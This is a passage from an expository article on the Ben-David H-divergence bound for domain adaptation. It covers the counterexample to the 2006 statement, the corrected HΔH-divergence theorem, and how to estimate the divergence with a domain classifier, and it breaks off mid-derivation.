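# The Ben-David H-divergence bound for domain adaptation, and what it says about skewed training data and balanced tests

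## Learning from one distribution and being tested on another

Domain adaptation studies classifiers that are trained on one kind of data and used on another. For example, a company might build a spam filter from its existing users' mail and install it for a new user, or a hospital might fit a diagnostic model to its own patients and lend it to a rural clinic. The standard theory of learning covers neither case, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) proved an upper bound on the error when the two distributions differ. Roughly, the error on the new data is at most the error on the old data, plus a measure of how far the two distributions differ in ways the available classifiers can detect, plus the combined error of the single classifier that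 does best on both.

People also use the same bound to argue that a model trained on skewed data, mostly from a majority group, has only a weak guarantee on a test where all groups are equally common. Judging that argument requires knowing what such a guarantee is and what it assumes.

### Error and the choice of a classifier

Take a very crude spam filter that looks at one number, $x$, between 0 and 1: the share of an email's words that the recipient has used in their own writing. A probability distribution $D$ describes how often each value of $x$ turns up in the mail. A labelling function $f$ gives the right answer, $f(x)=1$ for spam and $f(x)=0$ for legitimate mail. (Where the same input can carry either label, $f(x)$ is the probability of label 1.) A hypothesis, or classifier, is a function $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to every input. Its error is the probability that it gets a random input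 wrong:

$$\varepsilon_D(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq f(x)].$$

The developer cannot compute this number directly, because $D$ and $f$ are unknown. However, the developer has a sample of $m$ labelled emails and can compute the empirical error $\hat\varepsilon(h)$, the fraction of the sample that $h$ gets wrong. The obvious method, called empirical risk minimisation, is to choose whichever hypothesis has the lowest empirical error.

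The recipe fails badly when it is applied to all possible functions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a predictor that memorises the label of every training example and answers 0 for everything else. Its empirical error is zero, but its true error is one half if half of all inputs have label 1 and each individual input has negligible probability. To avoid this, the learner chooses a restricted set of candidates, called the hypothesis class $H$, before looking at the data. For the spam filter, $H$ could be the set of thresholds, where each hypothesis marks an email as spam if $x$ falls below a cut-off $a$.

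### Uniform convergence and VC dimension

If a hypothesis is fixed before the sample is drawn, its empirical error estimates its true error in the same way that a poll estimates public opinion. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, the empirical error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95 per cent confidence when $m$ is 10,000.

But the learning procedure chooses its hypothesis after seeing the sample, by searching all of $H$ for the one with the lowest empirical error. If $H$ is rich enough, it will contain a hypothesis that does well on the sample by luck. The theory therefore needs a stronger property called uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, empirical error is close to true error for every hypothesis in $H$ at once, including whichever one the procedure chooses.

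For binary classification, uniform convergence holds exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds, which assign 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it, have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label but cannot give the lower of two points a 0 and the higher a 1. Intervals, which assign 1 inside and 0 outside, have VC dimension 2 because they can label two points in every way but cannot give three points in order the labels 1, 0, 1. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class built from sine waves that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

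With VC dimension $d$, Ben-David and colleagues use the guarantee in this form: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon(h)\le\hat\varepsilon(h)+\sqrt{\frac{4}{m}\left(d\log\frac{2em}{d}+\log\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

For thresholds ($d=1$), with 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is 0.078, so the true error is at most 7.8 percentage points above the empirical error. With a million examples, the margin falls to 0.9 points. With 10,000 examples and $d=1000$, the square root is about 1.26. No error can exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless, and is usually called vacuous. On a task with two equally common classes, an upper bound of 0.5 or more is vacuous in practice, because flipping a coin gives an error of 0.5.

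### A cap is not a forecast

For thresholds there is a much more direct argument, also in *Understanding Machine Learning*, and comparing it with the general formula is instructive. Suppose some cut-off $a^*$ classifies all mail correctly. Mark off a strip just below $a^*$ that holds a small probability $\varepsilon$ of the mail, and another just above it that holds the same. If the sample contains at least one email in each strip, then a cut-off that fits the sample perfectly must fall between those two emails, and its true error is at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that all $m$ emails miss a given strip is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are two strips, so

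$$m\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough. For an error of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, that is 369 emails.

By the same argument, the error with 10,000 emails is at most 0.04 per cent. The general formula gave 7.8 per cent for the same procedure on the same data. Both bounds are correct, but the general one is much larger because it has to hold for every class of VC dimension 1, every distribution and every labelling function, including noisy ones that no threshold fits.

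An upper bound limits how high a classifier's error can be, but the true error may be far lower. Replacing the bound with a looser one doesn't change the classifier. A classifier with a bound of 40 per cent could even have a lower true error than one with a bound of 10 per cent, such as 3 per cent compared with 8. A weaker guarantee therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is worse.

### Where the ordinary guarantee lapses

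Everything so far involved one distribution. Now the training data come from a source distribution, $D_S$, and the model $h$ is tested on a target distribution, $D_T$. Its errors on the two distributions are $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$.

The strip argument shows what goes wrong. Suppose the source emails are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct cut-off is 0.5, and the learned one is 0.492. The filter errs only on emails between 0.492 and 0.5, which make up 0.8 per cent of the source mail. If half of a new user's mail falls in that range, the filter gets half of that user's mail wrong, even though neither the filter nor the definition of spam has changed. The proof limits how much source mail the strips can hold, but not how much target mail. More training data from the source would narrow the strips, but unless the learned cut-off is exactly right, there is still some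 target distribution on which the filter gets every email wrong.

So a guarantee for the target needs some limit on how much the two distributions can disagree. The most obvious measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

$$d_{TV}(D_S,D_T)=\sup_{B}\,\bigl|\Pr_{D_S}[B]-\Pr_{D_T}[B]\bigr|.$$

Suppose that all mail is in either English or French, and that 80 per cent is English in one mailbox and 30 per cent in another. If we record only the language, the probability of "English" differs by 0.5 between the mailboxes, and so does the probability of "French". The probabilities of "either language" and "neither" are the same in both. The distance is the largest of these differences, 0.5. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

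Feng and Tian (2024), in the course slides *Lecture 2*, define the distance as above. Ben-David and colleagues multiply this by 2, which would make the mailboxes 1.0 apart and the maximum distance 2. Formulas from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of 2 without either being wrong.

If the labelling function is the same for the source and target, the inputs that $h$ mislabels form the same event under both distributions, so the target error can exceed the source error by at most the total variation distance $d_{TV}$. In the strip example, this bound is large enough to cover the full increase in error. However, total variation counts every difference between the distributions, including those that cannot affect the error of any classifier in $H$.

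### From data streams to taggers

The remedy came from work on a different problem, in *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004), which presents a method for detecting when the process behind a stream of data has changed, for instance when the strength of the metal beams leaving a factory starts to drift. The method compares a fixed reference window of past data with a sliding window of recent data and raises an alarm when the two samples are too far apart. Total variation was a poor choice for measuring this distance. Two distributions can be 0.2 apart by the doubled convention even if they differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal is 5, a difference hardly anyone would care about. Worse, samples may not be enough to detect the distance. If the data can take $n$ different values, some distributions are a substantial distance apart, but samples much smaller than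 $n^{2/3}$ will probably fail to distinguish them. On the real line, no finite sample size is enough for all cases.

Kifer and colleagues therefore compared the two distributions only on events in a family $\mathcal{A}$ that the user picks. Someone monitoring pollution over a region, for example, might care about rectangles or circles on the map. The $\mathcal{A}$-distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event in the family. If the family has a finite VC dimension, samples of reasonable size are enough to estimate this distance.

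Two years later Ben-David and colleagues applied this idea to classifiers, using the hypothesis class to define the events. Besides the spam filter for a new user, they considered part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They had labelled examples from the *Wall Street Journal*, but their tagger had to work on biomedical abstracts from MEDLINE, for which they had plenty of text but no labels. The two sources have similar grammar but different vocabulary.

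### Kinds of shift

No theory can do much if the distributions can change arbitrarily, so people usually assume that something stays fixed. Write $P(x,y)$ for the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The email user above is an example. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency while $P(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. A classifier trained when the disease was rare will then underestimate how many people have it. These two assumptions are the most popular, according to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, but critics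 have called them insufficient for common adaptation tasks.

The skewed-data argument concerns a change in group proportions. The population consists of groups, each with its own distribution $P_k$, and only the mixing weights change:

$$P_S=\sum_k \pi_k^S P_k,\qquad P_T=\sum_k \pi_k^T P_k.$$

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) defines subpopulation shift this way. Amos Storkey listed the same idea as "source component shift" in his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues.

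If the groups are the classes, a change in their proportions is label shift. The shift is more complicated when each group combines a class with another attribute. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) uses the familiar example of a model that has to tell cows from camels, where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that the two go together in the training data but need not in the test data.

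Suppose 10,000 training photographs include 4,750 of cows on grass, 4,750 of camels on sand, 250 of cows on sand and 250 of camels on grass, while the test set has equal numbers of all four. Half the photographs in each set show cows, and half show grass. If $x$ is only the background, the probability of a cow given grass falls from 95 per cent in training to 50 per cent in the test set, which violates the covariate shift assumption. The probability of grass given a cow also falls from 95 to 50 per cent, which violates the label shift assumption. The kind of shift depends partly on what $x$ includes. If $x$ is the whole photograph and the animal is clearly visible, $x$ determines the label in both sets, so the covariate shift assumption holds.

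This matters for the bound because Ben-David and colleagues assumed in 2006 that source and target share one labelling function. The later journal version, *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), lets each domain have its own.

### The running case

The photographs are one example of the case used throughout this report. The training distribution is 95 per cent majority group and 5 per cent minority group, so the minority share $\pi$ is 0.05. The test distribution is half majority and half minority, and the distribution within each group is the same as in training. In the cow and camel data, the majority group is the animals on their usual background, and the minority group is those on other backgrounds. A training set of 10,000 then has 500 minority examples, and whether that is enough to learn from depends on the task.

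Researchers build datasets much like this on purpose. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, two majority groups each make up 45 per cent of the training data and two minority groups 5 per cent each, while each of the four makes up 25 per cent of the test data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset, now a common test of this problem, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

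## The bound, its proof and the correction of 2010

The theorem Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006 is false as stated. One line of its proof compares source and target on a set that the H-divergence may not cover, and the cow and camel photographs are a counterexample to the inequality. The correction replaces the H-divergence with the HΔH-divergence and keeps the rest of the argument.

### The statement of 2006

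The theorem separates an input from the features that the classifier sees. A representation $R$ maps each input $x$, such as a word in its sentence, to a point $R(x)$ in a feature space $Z$, such as a list of 200 numbers. The hypotheses in $H$ are functions from $Z$ to 0 or 1. If $x$ comes from the source distribution $D_S$, then $R(x)$ has a distribution of its own, $\tilde D_S$: the probability of a set of feature values is the probability that $R(x)$ falls in that set. The target distribution $D_T$ gives rise to $\tilde D_T$ in the same way. The label of a feature value is an average over the inputs that share it:

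$$\tilde f(z)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x)\mid R(x)=z].$$

The theorem includes the representation $R$ because the designer can choose it. A good representation makes the two distributions look alike while keeping the information needed to predict the label. A representation that discards all information makes them look identical, but then no hypothesis predicts well and λ becomes large. The proof allows $R$ to be any function fixed in advance, including one that leaves the input unchanged.

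Ben-David and colleagues wrote a single $\tilde f$ for source and target because the two share the labelling function $f$. But $\tilde f$ is an average of $f$ that depends on how often each input occurs, so it can differ between them. If $R$ keeps only the background of each photograph, and label 1 means "cow", then $\tilde f(\text{grass})$ is the probability of a cow given grass, which falls from 0.95 in the source to 0.5 in the target. The proof does not need $\tilde f$ to be the same for both.

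Now take a hypothesis $h$ and let $Z_h$ be the set of points to which it gives the answer 1. Writing $\Pr_S$ and $\Pr_T$ for probabilities under $\tilde D_S$ and $\tilde D_T$, the H-divergence is

$$d_H(\tilde D_S,\tilde D_T)=2\sup_{h\in H}\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_S[Z_h]-\Pr\nolimits_T[Z_h]\bigr|.$$

Let $h^*$ be the hypothesis in $H$ with the smallest sum of source error and target error, and let λ be that sum, $\lambda=\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$. The 2006 theorem is then as follows. If $H$ has VC dimension $d$ and the learner has $m$ labelled examples from the source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

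$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\hat\varepsilon_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{4}{m}\left(d\log\frac{2em}{d}+\log\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}+d_H(\tilde D_S,\tilde D_T)+\lambda.$$

The first two terms together are the usual bound on source error. The third accounts for the shift from source to target, and unlabelled samples from both are enough to estimate it. Nobody can compute the fourth without target labels, so Ben-David and colleagues assumed that it is small.

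Suppose the spam filter that looks at one number uses a cut-off that misclassifies 2 per cent of 10,000 training emails. The VC term is 0.078. Suppose also that, for every cut-off, the share of mail below it differs by at most 10 percentage points between the old users and the new one, so the H-divergence is at most 0.2. If some cut-off has error rates on the old users' mail and the new user's mail that add up to 1 per cent, the bound is 0.02 + 0.078 + 0.2 + 0.01, or about 31 per cent.

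### The proof and its third line

The idea of the proof is to compare $h$ with $h^*$, which does well on both distributions. The two hypotheses disagree on the set $Z_h\,\Delta\,Z_{h^*}$, the symmetric difference, which contains the points to which exactly one of them gives the answer 1. Abbreviate this set to $A$, and split λ into its target part $\lambda_T=\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ and its source part $\lambda_S=\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. The argument runs:

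$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(h)&\le\lambda_T+\Pr\nolimits_T[A]\\
&\le\lambda_T+\Pr\nolimits_S[A]+\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_S[A]-\Pr\nolimits_T[A]\bigr|\\
&\le\lambda_T+\Pr\nolimits_S[A]+d_H(\tilde D_S,\tilde D_T)\\
&\le\lambda_T+\lambda_S+\varepsilon_S(h)+d_H(\tilde D_S,\tilde D_T)\\
&=\lambda+\varepsilon_S(h)+d_H(\tilde D_S,\tilde D_T).
\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 holds because wherever $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. Line 2 replaces the probability that they disagree on the target with the probability that they disagree on the source, and adds the difference between the two. Line 3 replaces this difference with the H-divergence. Line 4 holds because when two binary classifiers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the probability that they disagree on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Line 5 combines the source and target errors of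 $h^*$ into λ. Finally, the VC guarantee replaces the true source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ with the empirical one.

The mistake is in line 3. The H-divergence limits the difference in probability for sets of the form $Z_g$, where $g$ is a hypothesis in $H$. But $A$ is a set on which two hypotheses disagree, and it may not have this form. With thresholds, for example, each $Z_h$ is everything below some cut-off, but two thresholds disagree on the strip between their cut-offs, which is not $Z_g$ for any single threshold $g$.

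It might seem that if the two distributions agree about $Z_h$ and about $Z_{h^*}$, they should more or less agree about where the two differ. They needn't, because

$$\Pr[Z_h\,\Delta\,Z_{h^*}]=\Pr[Z_h]+\Pr[Z_{h^*}]-2\Pr[Z_h\cap Z_{h^*}].$$

A small H-divergence keeps the first two probabilities on the right nearly equal between source and target, but it does not ensure this for the overlap.

### A counterexample with two features

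The cow and camel photographs change in this respect. Each photograph has two binary features. The first, $x_1$, is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and the second, $x_2$, is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The label is $x_1$. The class $H$ contains four hypotheses, which are $x_1$, $x_2$ and their complements $1-x_1$ and $1-x_2$.

| Photograph | Probability in training | Probability in the test |
|---|---|---|
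| Cow on grass | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Camel on sand | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Cow on sand | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Camel on grass | 0.025 | 0.25 |

In both columns, half of the photographs show cows and half show grass. So every set that a hypothesis in $H$ marks out has probability 1/2 under both distributions, and the H-divergence is 0. The hypothesis $x_1$ is always right, so λ is 0 as well.

The hypothesis $x_2$ predicts "cow" whenever the background is grass. It is wrong when the background is unusual for the animal, which happens 5 per cent of the time in training and 50 per cent of the time in the test. The 2006 inequality implies that its target error is at most 0.05 + 0 + 0, but the actual error is 0.5.

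The theorem still fails when the sampling terms are included. This $H$ has VC dimension 2, so with 10,000 training photographs and 95 per cent confidence the VC term is about 0.10. The empirical error of the background rule will be very close to 0.05, so the supposed upper bound is about 0.15 for a classifier that does no better than chance.

The statement also fails for classifiers that empirical risk minimisation could produce. In the example above, this method would choose $x_1$ over the background rule, $x_2$, because $x_1$ makes no mistakes on the training data. But if the training data contain no animals on unusual backgrounds, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both fit every training photograph, and the learner may return either one. The H-divergence and λ are still 0, while the background rule now has a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.5.

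The failure does not depend on $H$ being so small, although a larger class can hide it. If $H$ contains every linear classifier on the two features, it includes the rule that answers 1 only for cows on grass. Cows on grass make up 47.5 per cent of the training photographs and 25 per cent of the test ones, which raises the H-divergence to 0.45 and the 2006 bound for the background rule to 0.5, which is correct.

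Linear classifiers fail too, with different data. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane, with label 1 to the right of the vertical axis. The upper right and lower left quadrants together hold 95 per cent of the source and 50 per cent of the target, and the other two quadrants hold the rest. Each pair of quadrants splits its share equally. Within each quadrant, the points are spread evenly over all directions and over many distances from the origin, each a thousand times the one before.

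A linear classifier divides this plane with a straight line. Points much closer to the origin than the line all fall on the same side of it. For points much farther out, the line practically passes through the origin, and a line through the origin cuts both distributions in half. The line can therefore reveal a difference between source and target only among points about as far from the origin as the line itself, and these are a negligible part of the data if it covers enough distances. The H-divergence is then close to 0, and λ is exactly 0. Yet the rule "answer 1 above the horizontal axis" has an error of 0.05 on the source and 0.5 on the target.

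### The corrected theorem

The repair is to measure the divergence on the sets that the proof actually uses. Let $H\Delta H$ be the collection of all disagreements between two hypotheses in $H$: each member is a function that equals 1 where $h(x)\ne h'(x)$ and 0 elsewhere. The HΔH-divergence is

$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{D_S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr\nolimits_{D_T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\bigr|.$$

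As *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out, this is an H-divergence taken over a different class. The two classes can have no sets in common, as the photographs show. There, $H$ marks out the cows, the camels, the grass and the sand, while the disagreements are the empty set, the set of all photographs, the animals on their usual background and the animals on an unusual one.

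In the journal version, Ben-David and colleagues dropped $R$ from the notation and wrote $f_S$ and $f_T$ for the labelling functions of the two domains. They wrote $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ for the probability that $h$ and $h'$ disagree on a source input, and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ for the same probability on the target. Their Lemma 3 is the sound version of the faulty line: for any two hypotheses in $H$,

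$$\bigl|\varepsilon_S(h,h')-\varepsilon_T(h,h')\bigr|\le\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T).$$

By definition, the HΔH-divergence is twice the largest value that the left-hand side takes over all pairs of hypotheses, so half of it is at least the value for any one pair.

Theorem 2 then follows by the same route as before, for every $h$ in $H$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(h)&\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\\
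&\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\bigl|\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)-\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\bigr|\\
&\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)\\
&\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)\\
&=\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

Lines 1 and 4 use the triangle inequality for classification error, by which the disagreement between two functions is at most the sum of their disagreements with any third function. The third function is $h^*$ in line 1 and the source labelling function $f_S$ in line 4.

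In the photographs, animals on an unusual background make up 5 per cent of the training set and 50 per cent of the test set, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.45. The corrected bound for the background rule is 0.05 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.5, which is exactly its true error, so no general theorem built from these three quantities could give a smaller number here. For the rule $x_1$, which is always right, the bound is 0 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. The two bounds differ only in the source error term, by just 0.05.

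As published, Theorem 2 uses an estimate of the divergence from unlabelled samples $U_S$ and $U_T$ of size $m'$ each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S,U_T)+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the true source error, so a fully computable guarantee would also need the earlier VC term. The $2d$ in the square root stands for the VC dimension of $H\Delta H$. Ben-David and colleagues say this is at most twice the VC dimension of $H$, because a small network with two hidden units can represent any disagreement between two classifiers in $H$. That argument is about linear classifiers. For an arbitrary class, counting the possible labellings gives a limit of $10d$, which changes only the constant. The 4 in front of the square root could be a 2,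 because the theorem halves the divergence and so could also halve its margin of error.

The proof also works with a different choice of $h^*$. In their lecture slides, Feng and Tian use the hypothesis with the lowest target error, $h_T$, instead of the one with the lowest sum. If the learner minimises empirical error on the source, its source error can't exceed that of $h_T$ by more than a sampling term. Its target error is therefore at most

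$$\varepsilon_T(h_T)+2\,\varepsilon_S(h_T)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)$$

plus that sampling term. This version compares the learner with the best it could have done on the target. Unlike Theorem 2, it covers only the hypothesis that the learner picks, and not every hypothesis in $H$.

### Where the old inequality survives

The H-divergence is defined as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set in $H$. Half the divergence is therefore enough to bound the difference for a set in $H$, but line 3 of the 2006 proof used all of it. Because of this slack, the old inequality still holds for any class whose HΔH-divergence is at most twice its H-divergence.

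Thresholds are one such class. The probability of a strip is the probability of lying below its upper end minus that of lying below its lower end. Each of these two probabilities differs between source and target by at most half the H-divergence, so the strip's probability differs by at most the full H-divergence. The 31 per cent figure for the spam filter therefore still holds.

Some classes are closed under disagreement, meaning that for any $h$ and $h'$ in $H$, some hypothesis in $H$ assigns the label 1 to exactly the points where they differ. The class of all possible classifiers is an example. For such a class the two divergences are equal, and the divergence term in the corrected bound is half as large as in the old one. The correction can therefore lower the bound or raise it, as it does by 0.45 for the photographs.

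### The version with total variation

Theorem 1 of the journal version does without the hypothesis class altogether. Ben-David and colleagues write $d_1$ for the doubled total variation distance and prove that, for any hypothesis $h$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d_1(D_S,D_T)+\min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S-f_T|,\;\mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S-f_T|\bigr\}.$$

The last term, which replaces λ, is the average disagreement between the two labelling functions, measured on whichever distribution makes it smaller.

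The proof goes from source to target in two steps. First keep the source inputs and change the labelling function from $f_S$ to $f_T$. The error changes by at most $\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S-f_T|$. Then keep the labelling function $f_T$ and change the inputs. If $\varphi_S$ and $\varphi_T$ are the densities of the two distributions, the error changes by

$$\int\bigl(\varphi_T(x)-\varphi_S(x)\bigr)\,|h(x)-f_T(x)|\,dx.$$

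Changing the inputs first and the labels second gives the other term in the minimum.

Ben-David and colleagues bound the integral by replacing the difference of the densities with its absolute value, which gives $d_1$. This counts both the regions where the target has more probability than the source and the regions where it has less. But $|h-f_T|$ lies between 0 and 1, so the integral is largest when $h$ is wrong only where the target has more probability, and then it equals the total variation distance, which is half of $d_1$. Feng and Tian state the theorem in this sharper form. For the background rule, the published version gives 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95 and the sharper one gives 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

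The sharper form matches the HΔH bound on the photographs because the event on which the two distributions differ most, an animal on an unusual background, happens to be a disagreement between two hypotheses in $H$. In other cases the HΔH-divergence is far smaller than the total variation distance. For example, the earlier distributions that differ only in the ninth decimal give almost the same probability to every strip between two cut-offs, so the HΔH-divergence for thresholds is close to zero, although the total variation distance is 0.1.

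On the other hand, the HΔH bound includes λ even when source and target are identical. If the best hypothesis then has an error of 10 per cent, λ is 20 per cent and the HΔH bound for that hypothesis is 30 per cent. The total variation bound gives the correct value of 10 per cent. Feng and Tian note this factor of 3 as a drawback of the newer bounds, but neither theorem is better in every case.

### Who noticed, and what people still quote

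The correction was already in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007), which proved the bound with half the HΔH-divergence. Three of the 2007 paper's five authors, Blitzer, Crammer and Pereira, had also co-written the 2006 paper. People usually date the correction to 2010 because the journal version came out in print that year, after appearing online in October 2009.

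In the main text, Blitzer and colleagues describe their theorem as essentially a restatement of the 2006 theorem, with "a small correction to the statement". They explain the correction in a footnote to an appendix that they left out of the conference version and posted on their own websites. According to the footnote, the 2006 paper "incorrectly stated this inequality", with $d_H$ where $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ should have been.

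The correction changes the written bound only slightly, but it matters for skewed training data, where the shift may consist entirely of a change in how often two features occur together. In the photograph example, the old divergence term does not measure any of that shift.

Ben-David and colleagues are less open about the correction in the journal article, which most people now cite. They call the two conference papers "preliminary versions" and introduce Lemma 3 as a simple lemma, without mentioning the line it replaced. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the corrected theorem and describes the journal article as an extended version of the earlier results. A reader who knows only these two works would have no reason to think the 2006 statement was wrong.

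The 2006 form of the bound stayed in use. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) propose training a network so that its internal features predict the label but don't reveal whether an example came from the source or the target. To justify this, they quote the 2006 theorem, which uses the H-divergence instead of the HΔH-divergence. They conclude that once the features make the domains indistinguishable, a hypothesis with low source error will do well on the target.

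The photographs are a counterexample to this if $H$ is the class of four hypotheses. None of the four separates training photographs from test photographs better than chance, and λ is 0, yet the background rule's error rises from 5 per cent on the training photographs to 50 per cent on the test photographs. Ganin and colleagues report good results with their method, and it may work well, but the inequality they quote can't be the reason.

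Differences in notation make the error harder to spot. The correction changed the collection of sets used in the divergence, but the coefficient of the divergence also went from 1 in 2006 to 1/2 in the journal version, which can be mistaken for a change of convention or even an improvement. Both papers put a factor of 2 inside the divergence, and the 1/2 in the corrected theorem cancels it.

Other authors, including Feng and Tian, leave the 2 out of the divergence, so the correct coefficient is 1 again. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also defines the HΔH-divergence without the 2, and gives the total variation term as $2d_1$ where the journal version has $d_1$.

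| Source | Sets compared | Factor 2 inside the divergence | Coefficient in the bound | Divergence term for the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues, 2006; Ganin and colleagues | those marked out by $H$ | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Blitzer and colleagues; Ben-David and colleagues, journal version; Redko and colleagues | disagreements within $H$ | yes | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| Feng and Tian | disagreements within $H$ | no | 1 | 0.45 |

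The last column also provides a test of any version of the bound that uses λ. The background rule has a source error of 0.05 and a target error of 0.5, and λ is 0, so the formula is wrong if its divergence term is below 0.45.

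## Estimating the divergence with a classifier that tells the domains apart

The bound is useful in practice only if we can estimate its divergence term. We don't know the two distributions, but unlabelled samples from them are often easy to get. For example, the developer of the spam filter can collect a new user's mail without asking anyone to mark the spam. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second classifier on such samples to guess which domain an input came from.

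### What samples can and cannot measure

The total variation distance between two continuous distributions can't be estimated by computing the distance between a sample from each. Suppose we draw 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, then another 1,000 in the same way. The two samples will have no number in common, so the event "this number is in the first sample" has frequency 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The estimated distance is therefore 1, the maximum, however large the samples are, although the true distance is 0.

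More sophisticated estimates can also be unreliable. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) describes a pair of distributions over $n$ values that are very hard to tell apart. If $n$ is a million, both distributions give half their probability to the same 10,000 common values. The first spreads its other half over 250,000 rare values and the second over a different 250,000, so the total variation distance is 0.5.

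A statistician who doesn't know in advance which values are which has to look for values that turn up in both samples. With 1,000 draws from each distribution, the common values produce about 25 matching pairs, give or take 5. If the two distributions were identical, the rare values would add one more match on average, which is far too few to notice. Pairs of distributions like this one lead to the $n^{2/3}$ limit on sample size. Batu and colleagues claimed that limit in 2000, but their proof had gaps, which Paul Valiant later closed.

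The H-divergence escapes this problem because a simple class can split a sample in only a few ways. Two samples of size $m'$ contain $2m'$ points, which have $2^{2m'}$ subsets. Thresholds can mark out at most $2m'+1$ of these, one for each number of points below the cut-off, and a class of VC dimension $d$ can mark out roughly $(2m')^d$ at most. For any one of these subsets, the chance that the samples are badly misleading shrinks exponentially as $m'$ grows, so the chance that they mislead on any of them also becomes small. Lemma 1 of the journal version, which Ben-David and colleagues adapted from Kifer and colleagues, makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

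$$d_H(D_S,D_T)\le \hat d_H(U_S,U_T)+4\sqrt{\frac{d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $\hat d_H(U_S,U_T)$ is the H-divergence between the two samples. For thresholds, with 500,000 inputs from each domain and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 2. For linear classifiers on 200 features, which have VC dimension 201, it is 0.30, and for large neural networks it exceeds the whole scale.

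### From an error rate to a divergence

To compute $\hat d_H$, someone has to find the hypothesis in $H$ whose set differs most in frequency between the two samples. This turns out to be an ordinary classification problem:

1. Collect equally many unlabelled inputs from the source and the target.
2. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1, whatever its label in the original task.
3. Find the classifier in $H$ that predicts these new labels with the fewest mistakes.
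4. Write err for the fraction it gets wrong, and compute $\hat d_H = 2(1-2\,\text{err})$.

The formula follows from counting the two kinds of mistake. A domain classifier $h$ is wrong on the source inputs to which it gives the answer 1 and on the target inputs to which it gives the answer 0. Each domain supplies half the sample, so

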